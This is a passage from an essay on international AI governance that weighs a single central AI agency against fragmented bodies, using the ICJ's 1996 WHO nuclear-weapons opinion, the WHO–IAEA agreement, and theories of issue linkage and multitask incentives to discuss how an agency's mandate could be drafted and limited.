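Supporters of having several bodies assume that organizations will notice each other's work and adjust to it, and sometimes they do. In 2024 the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, which had overlapping members and expert groups, formed a joint partnership. Cihon and colleagues find the same pattern in trade, where many separate agreements came together in the WTO, but only after decades.

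The comparison with the internet suits some kinds of work better than others. Spare routes are useful on the internet because a message needs only one open route. A second report on the same danger is also useful, because one team may catch what the other missed, but a second binding rule on the same product burdens companies, which have to obey both. Spare routes also don't help if nobody has a duty to send the message, as with the hospital and the army.

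Three of the four Brookings authors have since turned to how so many bodies and rules can be coordinated. Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026), in *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape*, summarize a meeting about a draft report that sorts AI policy instruments into layers, from the abstract to the practical. The number of layers grew from eight to fifteen between 2020 and 2025. Participants did not think the growth was bad in itself, but they agreed that fragmentation can cause problems unless somebody deliberately maps and coordinates the instruments. Some said that smaller organizations and public bodies suffer most, because they spend their effort reconciling overlapping requirements instead of improving what they do. Tanner and colleagues still want to connect existing rules rather than merge them, but their position is more cautious than the earlier praise of redundancy,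 and they concede that someone has to pay for the work of coordination.

Cihon and colleagues warn that geopolitics may be the real obstacle to the common policy that supporters of one agency tend to assume it would produce. The World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the WTO had American support, and may simply have institutionalized American power. If a central AI agency lacked similar support, governments could continue their existing disagreements within it.

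Cihon and colleagues suggest watching how the existing bodies behave before deciding whether to centralize. They would ask whether the bodies' rules contradict each other, whether the bodies cooperate, and whether they fill gaps without being told to. So far, open contradictions seem rare outside military AI, and the bodies cooperate fairly often, as ITU and WHO do. They have done worse at filling gaps. People harmed by AI lack international redress, and the long weapons talks have been inconclusive. A new agency might organize redress, but it probably couldn't produce a weapons treaty, because it would still need the agreement of the states that oppose one.

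### When a slice is enough

Cihon and colleagues answer the complaint that AI is too ill-defined for one body by comparing it to energy and the environment, which are also hard to define but commonly have government ministries. The comparison shows that an institution can work without a perfect definition of its field. It is weaker evidence about an international agency, because a cabinet or head of government can settle disputes between ministries, while international organizations have nothing comparable above them. Cihon and colleagues themselves use the environment as an example of decentralized international governance. When environmental treaties overlap, the bodies that run them do not have to defer to the UN Environment Programme.

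Cihon and colleagues' other, more useful reply is that a central body could take on a group of linked issues, such as AI-enabled cyberwarfare, autonomous weapons and future machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. It could instead oversee the large-scale computing hardware that AI depends on. They do not choose between these designs, but either would leave most uses of AI to other bodies.

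An agency can reasonably govern only a slice of a field, as ICAO does by covering aviation but not shipping. A slice is a poor choice if its contents matter little, or if the agency can't control them without also controlling what lies outside. An agency for autonomous weapons alone would have an important subject, but an arms manufacturer might build its weapon around a civilian company's general-purpose model, which the agency might have no right to examine.

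An agency for computing hardware would have a narrower remit and perhaps a wider influence. Cihon and colleagues note that rules on computing power would affect almost every use of AI and that the supply is highly concentrated. Nabil objects that AI lacks the physical bottlenecks of nuclear technology, as do Roberts and colleagues. Their objection applies more to AI in general than to the most capable models. Nabil accepts that advanced systems need advanced computing infrastructure, and Kerry and colleagues write that, at least through 2024, only a few countries and large companies could afford to develop foundation models. Hardware controls would still be crude. They might limit who can train a very large model, but they would do nothing about an employer who misuses a small one.

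People who propose a narrow agency most often want it to govern catastrophic risk from frontier models. Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* (2025) is one example, and it gives the EU the leading role. Such an agency would not govern most uses of AI, but if a few models carry most of the danger of mass casualties, it would still cover most of what its founders care about. Whether a few models do carry most of that danger is disputed. Nabil wrote that scientists had reached no consensus on long-term existential risks, and Roberts and colleagues contrasted this lack of consensus with the agreement about nuclear weapons that helped the IAEA gain its powers. People who regard surveillance and biased hiring as the main dangers will think that the agency leaves out the most important part of AI.

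The critics' best objection to an agency that governs only a slice of AI is that it could weaken governance of the rest. Roberts and colleagues fear that new institutions would fragment the field further and weaken the authority of existing ones. They also accuse large technology companies of drawing attention away from harms that their products already cause and toward more speculative ones. An agency for frontier models need not take any legal power from the ILO or WHO, but it could compete with them for money, technical staff and ministers' time. States would have to weigh that competition against the harm the agency might prevent. They would face a similar problem if they gave the AI work to existing bodies, since the ILO and WHO would also need money and specialists.

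## What the law says when an agency exceeds its field

An international organization exceeds its powers, or acts *ultra vires*, when it does something its founding treaty does not allow, whether or not any other body objects. Critics who expect an AI agency to overreach mostly use the word more broadly, to mean that it would interfere with other bodies. The leading case on the legal test concerns the WHO, which in 1993 asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, whether using nuclear weapons was legal.

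### Speciality and implied powers

An international organization, unlike a state, cannot take up any subject it likes. In *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), its reply to the WHO, the International Court of Justice said that organizations have only the powers their founding states give them, within limits that depend on the common interests those states want to promote. The Court calls this the "principle of speciality". It quoted its predecessor's opinion that the European Commission of the Danube, which managed shipping on the river, had only the functions its statute gave it, but could exercise them fully wherever the statute did not restrict it.

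No founding treaty lists everything an organization will need to do. In 1948, after a series of attacks on UN staff, the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN could claim compensation from a state responsible for injuring someone on duty, which the UN Charter does not expressly address. In *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the Court reasoned that the UN had to send people to dangerous places, and that they could not work independently if they had to rely on their own governments for protection. It added that the UN could not function if fifty-eight foreign ministries had to act together on every claim. The Court concluded that the UN could bring such claims, because an organization has not only the powers its treaty states but also those it confers "by necessary implication as being essential to the performance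 of its duties".

Lawyers call these implied powers, and they disagree about how strictly to read "essential". According to *Advisory Jurisdiction of the ICJ*, a paper on the WHO case, some states argued that organizations exist only to perform the tasks set out in their treaties and whatever is absolutely necessary for them. Akande (1998), in *The Competence of International Organizations and the Advisory Jurisdiction*, would allow any action that aims to fulfil the organization's purposes and makes it more effective. This difference would matter a great deal to an agency whose purpose was "safe AI". A power to license data centers would probably make the agency more effective, but it would struggle to prove that it could not do its job without one.

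In 1996 the Court described implied powers as "subsidiary", meaning that they help an organization reach objectives it already has. An AI inspectorate could easily claim an implied power to keep copies of the records it examines, but it would struggle to claim one to tax the companies it inspects.

### The WHO's question about nuclear weapons

Vanuatu, Ecuador, Panama and Mexico proposed that the WHO go to the Court. Vanuatu's delegate blamed nuclear activity in the Pacific for cancers, miscarriages and birth defects among the islanders. The United Kingdom, the United States, France and Russia, all nuclear powers, objected, and the British delegate called the idea "pointless and expensive". *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Weeramantry* (1996) reports that the WHO's assembly approved the request by secret ballot in May 1993, with 73 votes in favor, 40 against and ten abstentions.

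The WHO asked whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach its obligations under international law, including the WHO constitution, given the weapons' effects on health and the environment. Before the vote, the WHO's legal counsel had advised that the organization's mandate covered the health effects of nuclear weapons and the question of whether using them would violate the WHO constitution, but did not normally cover the lawfulness of nuclear weapons in general.

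The General Assembly had authorized the WHO to seek advisory opinions, but only on legal questions within the scope of its activities. The Court agreed that the question was legal but found that it fell outside that scope. On July 8, 1996, it held by eleven votes to three that it could not give the opinion.

The Court relied mainly on a distinction between a weapon's effects and its legality. Article 2 of the WHO constitution lists 22 functions, and none mentions the legality of activities that endanger health. The WHO may study the health effects of nuclear weapons and take measures to protect people from them. But radiation injures people in the same way whether or not the attack was lawful, so the WHO would need the same studies, plans and procedures in either case. The last function, to take "all necessary action" to attain the organization's objective, did not change the result.

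The WHO also relied on primary prevention in its resolution. It reasoned that no health service could cope with a nuclear attack, so the only useful response was to prevent one, and that it needed to know the law to do so. The Court replied that the WHO could take only the preventive measures that fell within its listed functions. It also noted that the WHO's own experts had called prevention the only approach in a 1987 report, but had said it was not for them to outline the political steps.

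The Court also read the UN Charter as giving the UN general powers and the specialized agencies sectoral ones. The WHO's responsibilities are wide but limited to public health, and they "cannot encroach" on those of other parts of the UN system. The use of force and the regulation of armaments belong to the UN itself. The Court thought the term "specialized agency" would mean almost nothing if an agency could judge a weapon's legality merely by showing that the weapon affected its objectives.

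The assembly's vote could not give the organization a power it lacked, even if the majority followed every rule of procedure. On the same day, the Court agreed by thirteen votes to one to answer the General Assembly's question about nuclear weapons, as the text reprinted in *Advisory Opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2015) records. The judges were therefore willing to discuss nuclear weapons, but not at the request of a health organization.

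### The dissenting judges

In his dissent, Shahabuddeen (1996) thought the majority had misread the question. In his view, the WHO was asking whether a member state that used nuclear weapons would breach its obligations under the WHO constitution, not about nuclear weapons in general. An organization may need to know this to decide how to respond to a member whose conduct obstructs its work. He also argued that the Court had answered the question while claiming not to. If the WHO has no authority over the legality of such weapons, its constitution cannot contain a duty not to use them, so the answer is that a state using them breaches no such duty.

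*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Koroma* (1996) reviews the medical evidence at length. The WHO's studies estimated that a nuclear war would kill between one million and one billion people, depending on its scale, and that about 80 percent of health workers in the affected area would be killed or injured. Koroma concluded that putting the matter outside the WHO's activities "borders on the unreal".

Weeramantry's dissent bears most directly on AI, because he denied that speciality rules out overlap. Aircraft ventilation can concern both the WHO and ICAO, and unhealthy conditions in a paint factory both the WHO and the ILO. He wrote that states did not design the UN's organizations in a "fretwork pattern of neatly dovetailing components". Each body can notice aspects of a problem that the others would miss. He pointed out that the WHO had called in 1970 for a rapid prohibition of chemical and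 biological weapons, and he found no sign that any state had objected that this exceeded the organization's mandate.

The majority's distinction works better for treating victims than for preventing harm. Doctors can treat a burn without knowing whether the bombing was legal, but a legal ban is a way of preventing burns, and the WHO constitution allows the organization to propose treaties on health matters. Under the dissenters' approach, a health agency could claim a say in the legality of nearly everything, because almost any weapon, industry or trade policy affects someone's health. The majority did accept some overlap, since it agreed that the WHO could deal with the effects of nuclear weapons while the UN dealt with their legality, so the two sides were closer on this point than their language suggests.

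### How the WHO and the IAEA divided radiation

Organizations with neighboring fields usually negotiate the boundary between them and rarely ask a court to draw it. The WHO and the IAEA, for example, both deal with radiation, which is a health hazard and a by-product of the industry that the IAEA exists to promote. They negotiated an agreement that the IAEA's board approved in September 1958 and the WHO's assembly took up the following May.

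In the IAEA's *Proposed Agreement between the International Atomic Energy Agency and the WHO* (1958), the WHO recognizes that the IAEA has the main responsibility for encouraging and coordinating research on peaceful atomic energy and its practical use, "without prejudice" to the WHO's right to promote and coordinate international health work, including research, in all its aspects. Each organization may attend the other's meetings without a vote. If either plans a program on a subject in which the other may have a substantial interest, it must consult the other "with a view to adjusting the matter by mutual agreement".

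Campaigners have long said that this clause silenced the WHO on radiation. *At atom's mercy*, an article in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, blames the agreement for restricting what the WHO can report about the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident. It quotes a campaign website that alleges the WHO waited five years before visiting the most contaminated areas and never published the proceedings of its 1995 and 2001 conferences on the disaster.

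The wording does not support the strongest version of this charge. The clause requires both organizations to consult, but it contains no veto and no rule for what happens if they fail to agree. If they cannot agree on how to revise the treaty, either can end it at the end of the year by giving notice by June 30. The WHO also kept working on nuclear dangers. Weeramantry recounts that in 1960 it took up radioactive fallout from weapons tests, and in 1979 nuclear war, and that it later published a detailed report on what such a war would do to health services.

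However, that record is better evidence about weapons than about power stations, because the IAEA's interest lies in civilian nuclear energy. An official can also put off an awkward study to avoid a quarrel with a partner organization, and nobody could tell from a treaty's text. The confidentiality clause is a more concrete problem. The two secretariats promise to keep each other fully informed, but the clause lets each withhold information if it judges that sharing it would betray the confidence of a member or anyone else who supplied it.

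The IAEA concluded similar agreements with UNESCO, the ILO, ICAO, the FAO and the World Meteorological Organization. An AI agency would probably need at least as many, and it could not just copy the 1958 text. If its inspectors learned from a developer that a model misreads grainy images, a confidentiality clause like the IAEA's would allow them not to tell the WHO, and hospitals would go on using the model. The agreement would have to list the kinds of safety findings the agency must pass on, even when they came from a company's confidential files. It should also set a time limit for consultation, after which either body could go ahead alone.

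### A statute that names a subject

The WHO constitution names a subject, health, and also lists functions. The founders of an AI agency could rely much more on one than the other. A statute that relied mainly on the subject might tell the agency to promote the safe use of "artificial intelligence" and to take all necessary action to that end.

If a bank used AI to rank job applicants, this agency could study whether the software marked women down and publish guidance for employers. It would be hard to object that hiring was outside the agency's field, because hiring software is plainly AI, whereas the WHO had to argue that nuclear weapons were connected to health. A ruling that the bank had broken the law would be harder to justify. The agency can measure how the software treats women's applications without deciding whether the bank acted lawfully, just as the WHO can study radiation without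 judging an attack. If the statute did not mention binding decisions, the agency would have to claim an implied power to make them. The 1949 opinion is weak support for that claim, since it let the UN protect its own staff and gave it no new authority over private companies.

A tool that reads chest scans would fall within the fields of both the agency and the WHO. On Weeramantry's view both could work on it, with the agency testing the model's reliability and the WHO advising on how much evidence a hospital should ask for. If they disagreed, the principle of speciality would not settle which body's advice should prevail. They would need an agreement for that, and one that only required them to consult might not be enough.

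The 1996 opinion is most useful to a state that wants to keep the agency away from military systems. If the agency were a specialized agency of the UN, the state could quote the Court's statement that the regulation of armaments lies outside the competence of such agencies. The agency would reply that its statute covers all AI, including targeting software. The state would probably have the better case, because the Court was reluctant to read general words as a transfer of responsibility for weapons. The state's case would be weaker if the agency had a separate status like the IAEA's, or if its statute expressly mentioned weapons.

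### A statute that lists functions

Suppose the agency's main function under the statute is to inspect training runs that exceed a compute threshold, measured as the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The agency's authority would then depend on how a developer made the model, regardless of how customers use it.

The agency would have no authority over a small program that a bank trained on its own personnel files, however unfair the program was. If the bank instead rented a very large general-purpose model, the agency could inspect that model's training and might discover why it favored men, but it still could not rule on the bank's hiring. The same limits would apply to the chest-scan tool. A medical company may also train an existing large model a little more on X-ray images. The extra training alone would fall below the threshold, so the drafters would have to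 decide whether the original training counts toward the total.

This apparently modest statute could reach further into military activity than the broad one. It would cover a defense ministry that trained a model above the threshold, because the wording makes no exception for ministries. Inspectors also would not have to decide whether any weapon was lawful, the step that defeated the WHO. Governments with large military AI programs would presumably demand an exemption before signing. The drafters would then have to choose between exempting models that armed forces train and exempting models that armed forces use. The second exemption would be dangerous for the agency, because a developer could escape inspection by selling an ordinary commercial model to an army.

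A list of functions also leaves room for implied powers. Inspectors cannot visit a training run they do not know about, so a power to require developers to announce large runs in advance might well count as essential. A power to stop a run is more doubtful, because the agency can complete an inspection without it. But if the statute also said that the purpose of inspection was to prevent mass casualties, the agency could argue that inspection was pointless unless it could act on what it found. Drafters who want an agency that only inspects should therefore say so expressly.

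They should be equally careful about who can change the threshold. If the agency's board could lower it by a simple majority, a few votes might bring thousands of ordinary models under inspection, and the agency would have expanded greatly without exceeding its powers.

### Who would enforce the limits

No standing body enforces the principle of speciality. The Court accepts that each organ of an organization must, at least at first, decide for itself what it may do. It examined the WHO's powers only because the WHO asked it for an advisory opinion. Only states can be parties to the Court's ordinary cases, so a developer that objected to an inspection could not sue the agency there. Advisory opinions are not binding in themselves. In *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), the Court held by nine votes to five that the costs of the UN's operations in the Congo and the Middle East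 were expenses of the organization. France and the Soviet Union, which regarded some of that spending as unlawful, still refused to pay.

States that think an agency has gone too far therefore rely mostly on votes, budgets and the threat to leave. They also have a legal reason to object early, because the Court interprets a founding treaty partly by looking at later practice that shows the members agree on what the treaty means. The WHO's request could not count as such practice, partly because so many members had opposed it. If an AI agency issued rulings on hiring software for ten years without any government complaining, its lawyers could argue much more convincingly that the members had accepted the new role.

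The law is an obstacle to an agency that claims a field its statute never mentions, as the WHO found. It gives much less protection against an agency whose founders assigned it the whole of "artificial intelligence", because most of what critics fear would then be within its field. The founders would have to write limits into the statute, through a closed list of binding powers and express exclusions for the work of other bodies. They could also make those limits easier to enforce by copying Article 75 of the WHO constitution, which lets states take disputes about its meaning to the International Court of Justice without waiting for the organization to ask for an opinion.

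## Theories of how many issues one institution should cover

Founders who want to write limits into an AI agency's statute first have to decide which issues belong together. Economists and political scientists have studied this choice in trade, pollution, the European Union and job design. None of the theories below is about AI, and some of their assumptions fit it badly, but they explain why states might want a wide mandate or a narrow one.

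### Two states and four issues

The numbers here are illustrative. State A values a pact against catastrophic AI risk at +5, and common rules on speech and on labor at −3 each. State B values the pact at −2, perhaps because inspections would slow its developers, and access to advanced technology at +4. Suppose State A is indifferent to technology access, and State B is indifferent to the rules on speech and labor. Suppose also that each state joins an agency if its values for the issues the agency covers add up to more than zero.

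| What the agency covers | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic-risk pact only | +5, joins | −2, refuses |
| Pact, speech and labor | −1, refuses | −2, refuses |
| Pact and access to technology | +5, joins | +2, joins |
| All four issues | −1, refuses | +2, joins |

State B stays out of the narrow pact, and State A stays out if speech and labor are added. An agency can therefore lose members by widening its mandate or by narrowing it. Of the four mandates in the table, only the pact with access to technology attracts both states, and that result depends on what these two states want. If State A has to supply the technology, it still gains as long as doing so lowers its payoff by less than 5.

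States can combine several issues in one agreement, with each state accepting a loss on one issue in exchange for a gain on another. Political scientists call this issue linkage, and it is the main theoretical reason to give an agency a wider mandate than its central task requires.

### Why states link issues

Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, assume that states design institutions deliberately to serve their own interests. They also assume that states care enough about the future for cooperation to be possible, that negotiating and running an institution takes resources, and that states dislike risk. From these assumptions they draw three conjectures about when an institution will cover more issues.

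They expect scope to grow when more states with more varied interests take part, because states that rank issues differently can trade concessions. Environmental agreements, for instance, often include technology and development aid for poorer countries that care less about the environment. They also expect scope to grow when an agreement benefits some states mainly at the expense of others, because adding a second issue lets the winners compensate the losers. Examples of such compensation are State B's technology and the peaceful nuclear technology that the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered to states that gave up nuclear weapons.

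The third conjecture is that states link issues when they are tempted to cheat. The United States might put a tariff on European wine if it did not expect Europe to retaliate against American beef. A little arithmetic shows how this works. Suppose a state gains G by cheating once and then loses L in every later period because the others stop cooperating. It keeps its promise if

G ≤ L × d / (1 − d)

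where d, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to the next period compared with the present one. If d is 0.8, the state compares G with four times L.

In an illustrative case, a state has made promises on two issues. If it cheats on the first, it gains 6 and loses 1 per period, which is worth 4 in total, so it cheats. If it cheats on the second, it gains 2 and loses 3 per period, which is worth 12 in total, so it cooperates. If cheating on either issue ends cooperation on both, the state compares a gain of 8 with a loss of 16 and keeps both promises. Linkage works here because the loss from cheating on the second issue exceeds the gain by more than enough to cover the shortfall on the first.

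But if cheating on the first issue gained the state 20, it would get 22 from breaking both promises and 16 from keeping them. It would therefore break both, including one it would have kept if the issues had been separate. Koremenos and colleagues call this risk unraveling and list it among the drawbacks of linking issues. It matters for AI because a government might believe that the first country to build a far more capable model would gain a lasting advantage. If cooperation on air safety or disease reporting depended on a pact to limit such models, one government's decision to cheat on the pact could damage that cooperation too.

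Linking issues also slows bargaining and gives each state more chances to block a deal until it gets extra benefits. Koremenos and colleagues therefore expect states to add issues until the drawbacks of adding another roughly equal the benefits. This prediction is reasonable but hard to test, because nobody can measure these drawbacks and benefits well enough to say that an institution covers one issue too many.

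*Rational Design* (2001), a concluding article by Koremenos and colleagues, reports how well eight case studies supported their conjectures on all aspects of design, including membership and voting. Nearly 70 percent of the findings were strongly positive and about 11 percent strongly negative. The evidence on scope is much thinner. No study tested the conjecture about varied members. Mitchell and Keilbach's study of environmental agreements supported the other two, while Richards's study of aviation counted, with some qualification, against the one about compensation. Koremenos and colleagues call the support for these two conjectures strong, but it comes from a single study. The researchers also concentrated on the conjectures most relevant to their own cases.

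Mitchell and Keilbach's study helps explain which kind of linkage works. When some states pollute and others suffer, the polluters refuse to join an institution that relies on sanctions, because they know they would be the ones punished. The victims have to offer them something instead. Excluding the polluters doesn't help either. If German factories dump chemicals in a river that flows to the Netherlands, an agreement without Germany won't stop the chemicals from reaching the Dutch. By the same reasoning, an AI pact that excluded a reluctant country with leading developers would be easier to enforce among its members but would leave much of the danger unaddressed.

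Richards found that governments regulating air fares also had to regulate the other ways in which airlines compete, such as food and seat comfort. Aviation already included so much that they had no need to link it to other issues. Koremenos and colleagues concede that this exposes an old difficulty, since states partly decide for themselves what counts as one issue. The conjectures include no rule for counting issues, so an agency for all of AI has a narrow scope if AI is one issue and a very wide scope if hiring, medicine and weapons are three.

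Koremenos and colleagues also say that their framework needs a fuller account of power. Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, goes further and calls explanations of this type "weak and incomplete" for explaining why informal organizations of states have become so common. A powerful state may get the mandate it prefers even if a different mandate would serve the members better as a group.

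### When issues affect one another

In the two-state example, each issue has a fixed value whatever happens to the others. In practice, cooperation on one issue can help or hinder another. Johnson and Urpelainen (2012), in *A Strategic Theory of Regime Integration and Separation*, call these effects positive and negative spillovers. They ask when states that disagree about which issues are important will merge the institutions for two issues or keep them separate.

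Johnson and Urpelainen argue that only negative spillovers between issues encourage states to integrate them. When spillovers are positive, cooperation on one issue already helps the other, so states that care about the second benefit without integration. Integrating the two would let a dispute over either issue delay both.

A negative spillover gives the states it harms a reason to want a say in the other institution's rules. Suppose a strict security rule for AI models brings one group of states a benefit of 4 and another group a loss of 2, because it stops developers from sharing models that poorer countries use. A milder rule brings the first group a benefit of 3 and does the second no harm. A separate security body run by the first group would choose the strict rule, for a combined gain of 2. In a joint institution, the second group could bargain for the milder rule, for a combined gain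 of 3, and offer the first group something in return.

The conflict between ozone and climate policy over HFCs fits the theory only in part. The negative spillover did lead states to extend the ozone treaty to cover HFCs, but they acted very slowly and kept the ozone and climate institutions separate.

The argument about positive spillovers also depends on the benefit spreading without anyone having to share it. If a security agency makes a model harder to steal, hospitals that use the model are safer even if the agency doesn't know about them. But a discovery that the model misreads grainy images helps a hospital only if someone passes it on. States can address this by creating a duty to report such discoveries, which is a much smaller step than merging agencies.

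In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) answers, for systems in general, how strong a connection has to be before two issues belong together. He imagines a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well, and the partitions that divide each room into cubicles insulate poorly. At the start, every cubicle has a different temperature. After several hours, the cubicles within each room are almost equally warm, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building has nearly the same temperature.

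Simon represents the heat flow between each pair of cubicles, per degree of temperature difference, by a coefficient. He arranges these coefficients in a table with cubicles from the same room next to each other. The large coefficients then form blocks along the diagonal, and all those outside the blocks are small. He calls such a system "nearly decomposable." He concludes that each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and that in the long run the others affect it only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building.

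Simon compares the walls to the boundaries between departments in an organization. The theory implies that strongly connected international issues belong in one institution, while weakly connected ones can go to separate institutions that exchange occasional summaries. The mathematics is sound, but it applies only if the connections between the separated issues are weak, and Simon did not test it on international institutions.

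He also gives an exception that fits general-purpose AI better than his rule does. Most industries in an economy depend heavily on only a few others, but consumption is strongly connected to nearly all of them. A widely used model is in a similar position. Hiring and tumor detection have little to do with each other directly, yet an employer and a hospital may rely on the same model. This favors one body for the models and separate bodies for their uses, rather than a single body for everything. But summaries would not always be enough. A medical regulator who learned that a model was 99 percent reliable overall would still need to know about the grainy images.

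A shared name does not prove that issues are connected. Koremenos and colleagues write that in the negotiations on the law of the sea, states could not separate control over coastal waters from fishing rights because each affected the other. Other issues had little in common, they add, and diplomats joined them mainly by treating the sea as the "common heritage of mankind". The phrase "artificial intelligence" may also group issues that have little in common. For example, a hiring program that a bank trained on its own files and a missile's guidance software may share nothing that an agency could inspect once for both.

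### Members who want different policies

Even when issues are closely connected, a common policy has a price for countries that would have chosen another one. Alesina, Angeloni and Etro (2005), in *International Unions*, weigh that price against the benefits of acting together. They imagine countries of equal size that differ only in how much they value a public good, and that can form a union to provide it. The utility of country i in the union is

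Uᵢ = y − gᵢ + aᵢ H(gᵢ + b Σgⱼ)

where y is its income, gᵢ is what it spends on the public good, and Σgⱼ is what the other members spend. The number b, between 0 and 1, is the share of the others' spending that also benefits country i, and aᵢ measures how much the country values the good. H increases with total provision, but by less and less.

In what Alesina and colleagues call a rigid union, every member must spend the same amount, and majority voting selects the amount preferred by the country with the middle value of a. Suppose a union has eleven members, that middle value is 1, and H is the natural logarithm. A country with a value of 0.3 would spend 0.3 by itself but must spend 1 as a member, which lowers its utility by about 0.34. If b is 0.1, the other ten members' spending raises its utility by only about 0.21, so it stays out. If b is 0.5, their spending raises its utility by about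 0.54, so it joins. More generally, Alesina and colleagues predict that members will have similar preferences, and that larger cross-border effects will either enlarge the union or leave its size unchanged.

Their most relevant result compares two rules for unions that handle several policies. Under the first, the union can take up any policy by majority vote after it has formed. The country with the middle preferences then centralizes all of them, since it always gets the level it wants. Countries with other preferences foresee this, and some never join. Under the second rule, members first vote on a list of policies to centralize and can't go beyond it. The resulting union is at least as large as under the first rule and centralizes no more policies, and a majority of its members prefer it.

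The risk of later expansion is a good argument for writing a closed list of issues into an AI agency's statute. A state might support a pact on catastrophic risk but refuse to sign if a later majority could add speech and labor. A promise not to add them would do little to reassure it, because the majority would have a strong incentive to break the promise once the state had joined.

The model fits AI poorly in one respect, because it assigns each country a single value of *a* for all policies. A country that wants more of one public good therefore wants more of every other, whereas State A wants a great deal of one policy and none of two others. The model also cannot represent State B's bargain, in which a country accepts a policy it dislikes to get one it wants. A closed list helps only if the founders include the issues they need for such bargains before closing it.

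Alesina and colleagues also assume that only members benefit from the union's spending. They say relaxing this assumption would not change the essential results, but it could matter a great deal for catastrophic risk. A pact that prevented an engineered pandemic would also protect countries outside it, so some might prefer to let others bear the cost.

The European Union, the main case Alesina and colleagues have in mind, does not clearly confirm their theory. Since the 1990s it has taken on many more policies, and many countries have applied to join. The researchers admit that these applications seem to contradict their prediction of a union that stays too small, but they point to members' growing reluctance to accept parts of the common agenda, the EU's falling popularity and the trouble over a European constitution. These are signs of strain, but nobody can observe how many members the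 EU would have had with fewer powers.

A union can also let some members go further than others, as EU countries did with the single currency. In the model, the union is then at least as large as under either voting rule, though the middle country may be worse off. Opt-outs would keep State A in an agency that also dealt with speech and labor, but they can destroy a linkage. If State B could take the technology and decline the pact, it would certainly do so, because it would gain 4 instead of 2. An AI agency would have to make the pact a condition of receiving the technology and leave the other subjects optional.

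### Tasks that are hard to measure

The agency's staff still have to turn an agreed list of issues into work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study an employer, the principal, who wants a worker, the agent, to do several tasks but cannot measure all of them equally well. In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores has a reason to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure.

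They assume that pay rises in a straight line with measured performance, that measurement contains random error, and that the worker dislikes risk. If the employer can measure only the first of two tasks, and wants some work on both, the best reward for each measured unit of that task is

p = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on each task, r is the worker's dislike of risk, and σ² is the size of the measurement error. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which effort on each task makes further effort on that task harder. C₁₂ is the rate at which effort on one task makes effort on the other harder, and it is large when the two compete for the same time and attention.

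For example, if B₁ and B₂ are 4, C₁₁ and C₂₂ are 2, and rσ² is 0.5, the best reward is 2 when the tasks do not compete at all. It falls to about 1.1 when C₁₂ is 1, and to zero when C₁₂ is 2, where each hour spent on one task is an hour lost to the other. Measuring the first task more precisely would not change that last result, because the problem is that nobody can measure the second task.

Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that an employer with two workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong rewards, and give the rest to the other. For AI, this would mean separating work with countable results, such as inspecting training runs, from work such as protecting employees' dignity. If governments judged a combined agency by how many inspections it completed, its director would have good reason to move staff from protecting dignity to inspecting training runs.

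The cited evidence comes from business. Studies of electronics firms found that companies tended to employ their own salespeople rather than use independent agents when individual sales were hard to measure. In fast food, franchise holders keep at least 90 percent of their sales revenue after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants usually receive no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Both patterns fit the theory, but they concern ownership and pay, and offer little evidence on how to divide subjects between international organizations.

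An AI agency would also have many principals who disagreed about its purpose, and its staff would not work on commission. The basic worry still applies, even to a narrow agency, because governments can reward an agency with money and praise. Inspections are easy to count, but their purpose is to prevent catastrophes, and a year without a catastrophe may be due to good work or luck. A director could fill the annual report with visits to well-run companies and put off the difficult search for secret training runs.

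### Which facts about AI would decide the matter

Whether a narrow pact is enough depends first on which states must join. If only a few countries can train the most dangerous models, and all of them resemble State A, the pact doesn't need to cover other issues, and State B's absence does little harm. If State B has leading developers, or could host a company that wants to escape inspection, the other members need to offer it something to get it to join.

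If State B wants advanced chips in return, they might let it train the models that the pact exists to control. Linkage would then reduce the +5 that State A expected. Medical software or training for officials would add much less danger, but might be worth too little to State B to outweigh the −2.

The contrast Guey and colleagues found between AI institutions focused on development and those focused on rights suggests that both kinds of state exist. Many governments might have little interest in a pact that offered nothing for development, and some of them might reject one that included common rules on rights. But official documents show only which subjects governments emphasize, not how much they would give up for them.

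Asking the governments would not settle the question. Koremenos and colleagues note that states may have reasons to misrepresent what they want, and linkage gives them another. If State B valued the pact at +1, it could still claim to value it at −2 to obtain the technology as well. Founders could offer the narrow pact first and see who signs. A state that signed would have shown that it needed no added inducement, but a refusal would be ambiguous, because a state that valued the pact would also refuse if it expected a better offer.

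## How nuclear, aviation, trade and environmental bodies set their limits

Nuclear science, aviation, trade and the environment all reach into many other fields, so governments had to decide how much of each to give to one body. They limited the IAEA's inspections to certain materials, ICAO's rules to one activity, civil aviation, and the WTO's rules to government measures that affect trade. They discussed creating a single strong environmental organization for decades but never did.

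### Counting uranium and plutonium

The first plans for international control of nuclear energy went much further than the IAEA does. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan, both American proposals from 1946, would have given an international organization control of the raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities (Hatz, 2025, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*). The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, reportedly because it looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance. The IAEA, which began work in 1957, leaves nuclear plants to states and companies and checks what happens to the material.

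Doctors use nuclear science to treat tumors, plant breeders use it to produce new crops, and power companies use it to generate electricity. IAEA safeguards inspectors deal with only a small part of the field, because Article XX of the agency's Statute lists the materials relevant to their work. The article defines "special fissionable material" as plutonium-239, uranium-233 and enriched uranium, and "source material" as natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium.

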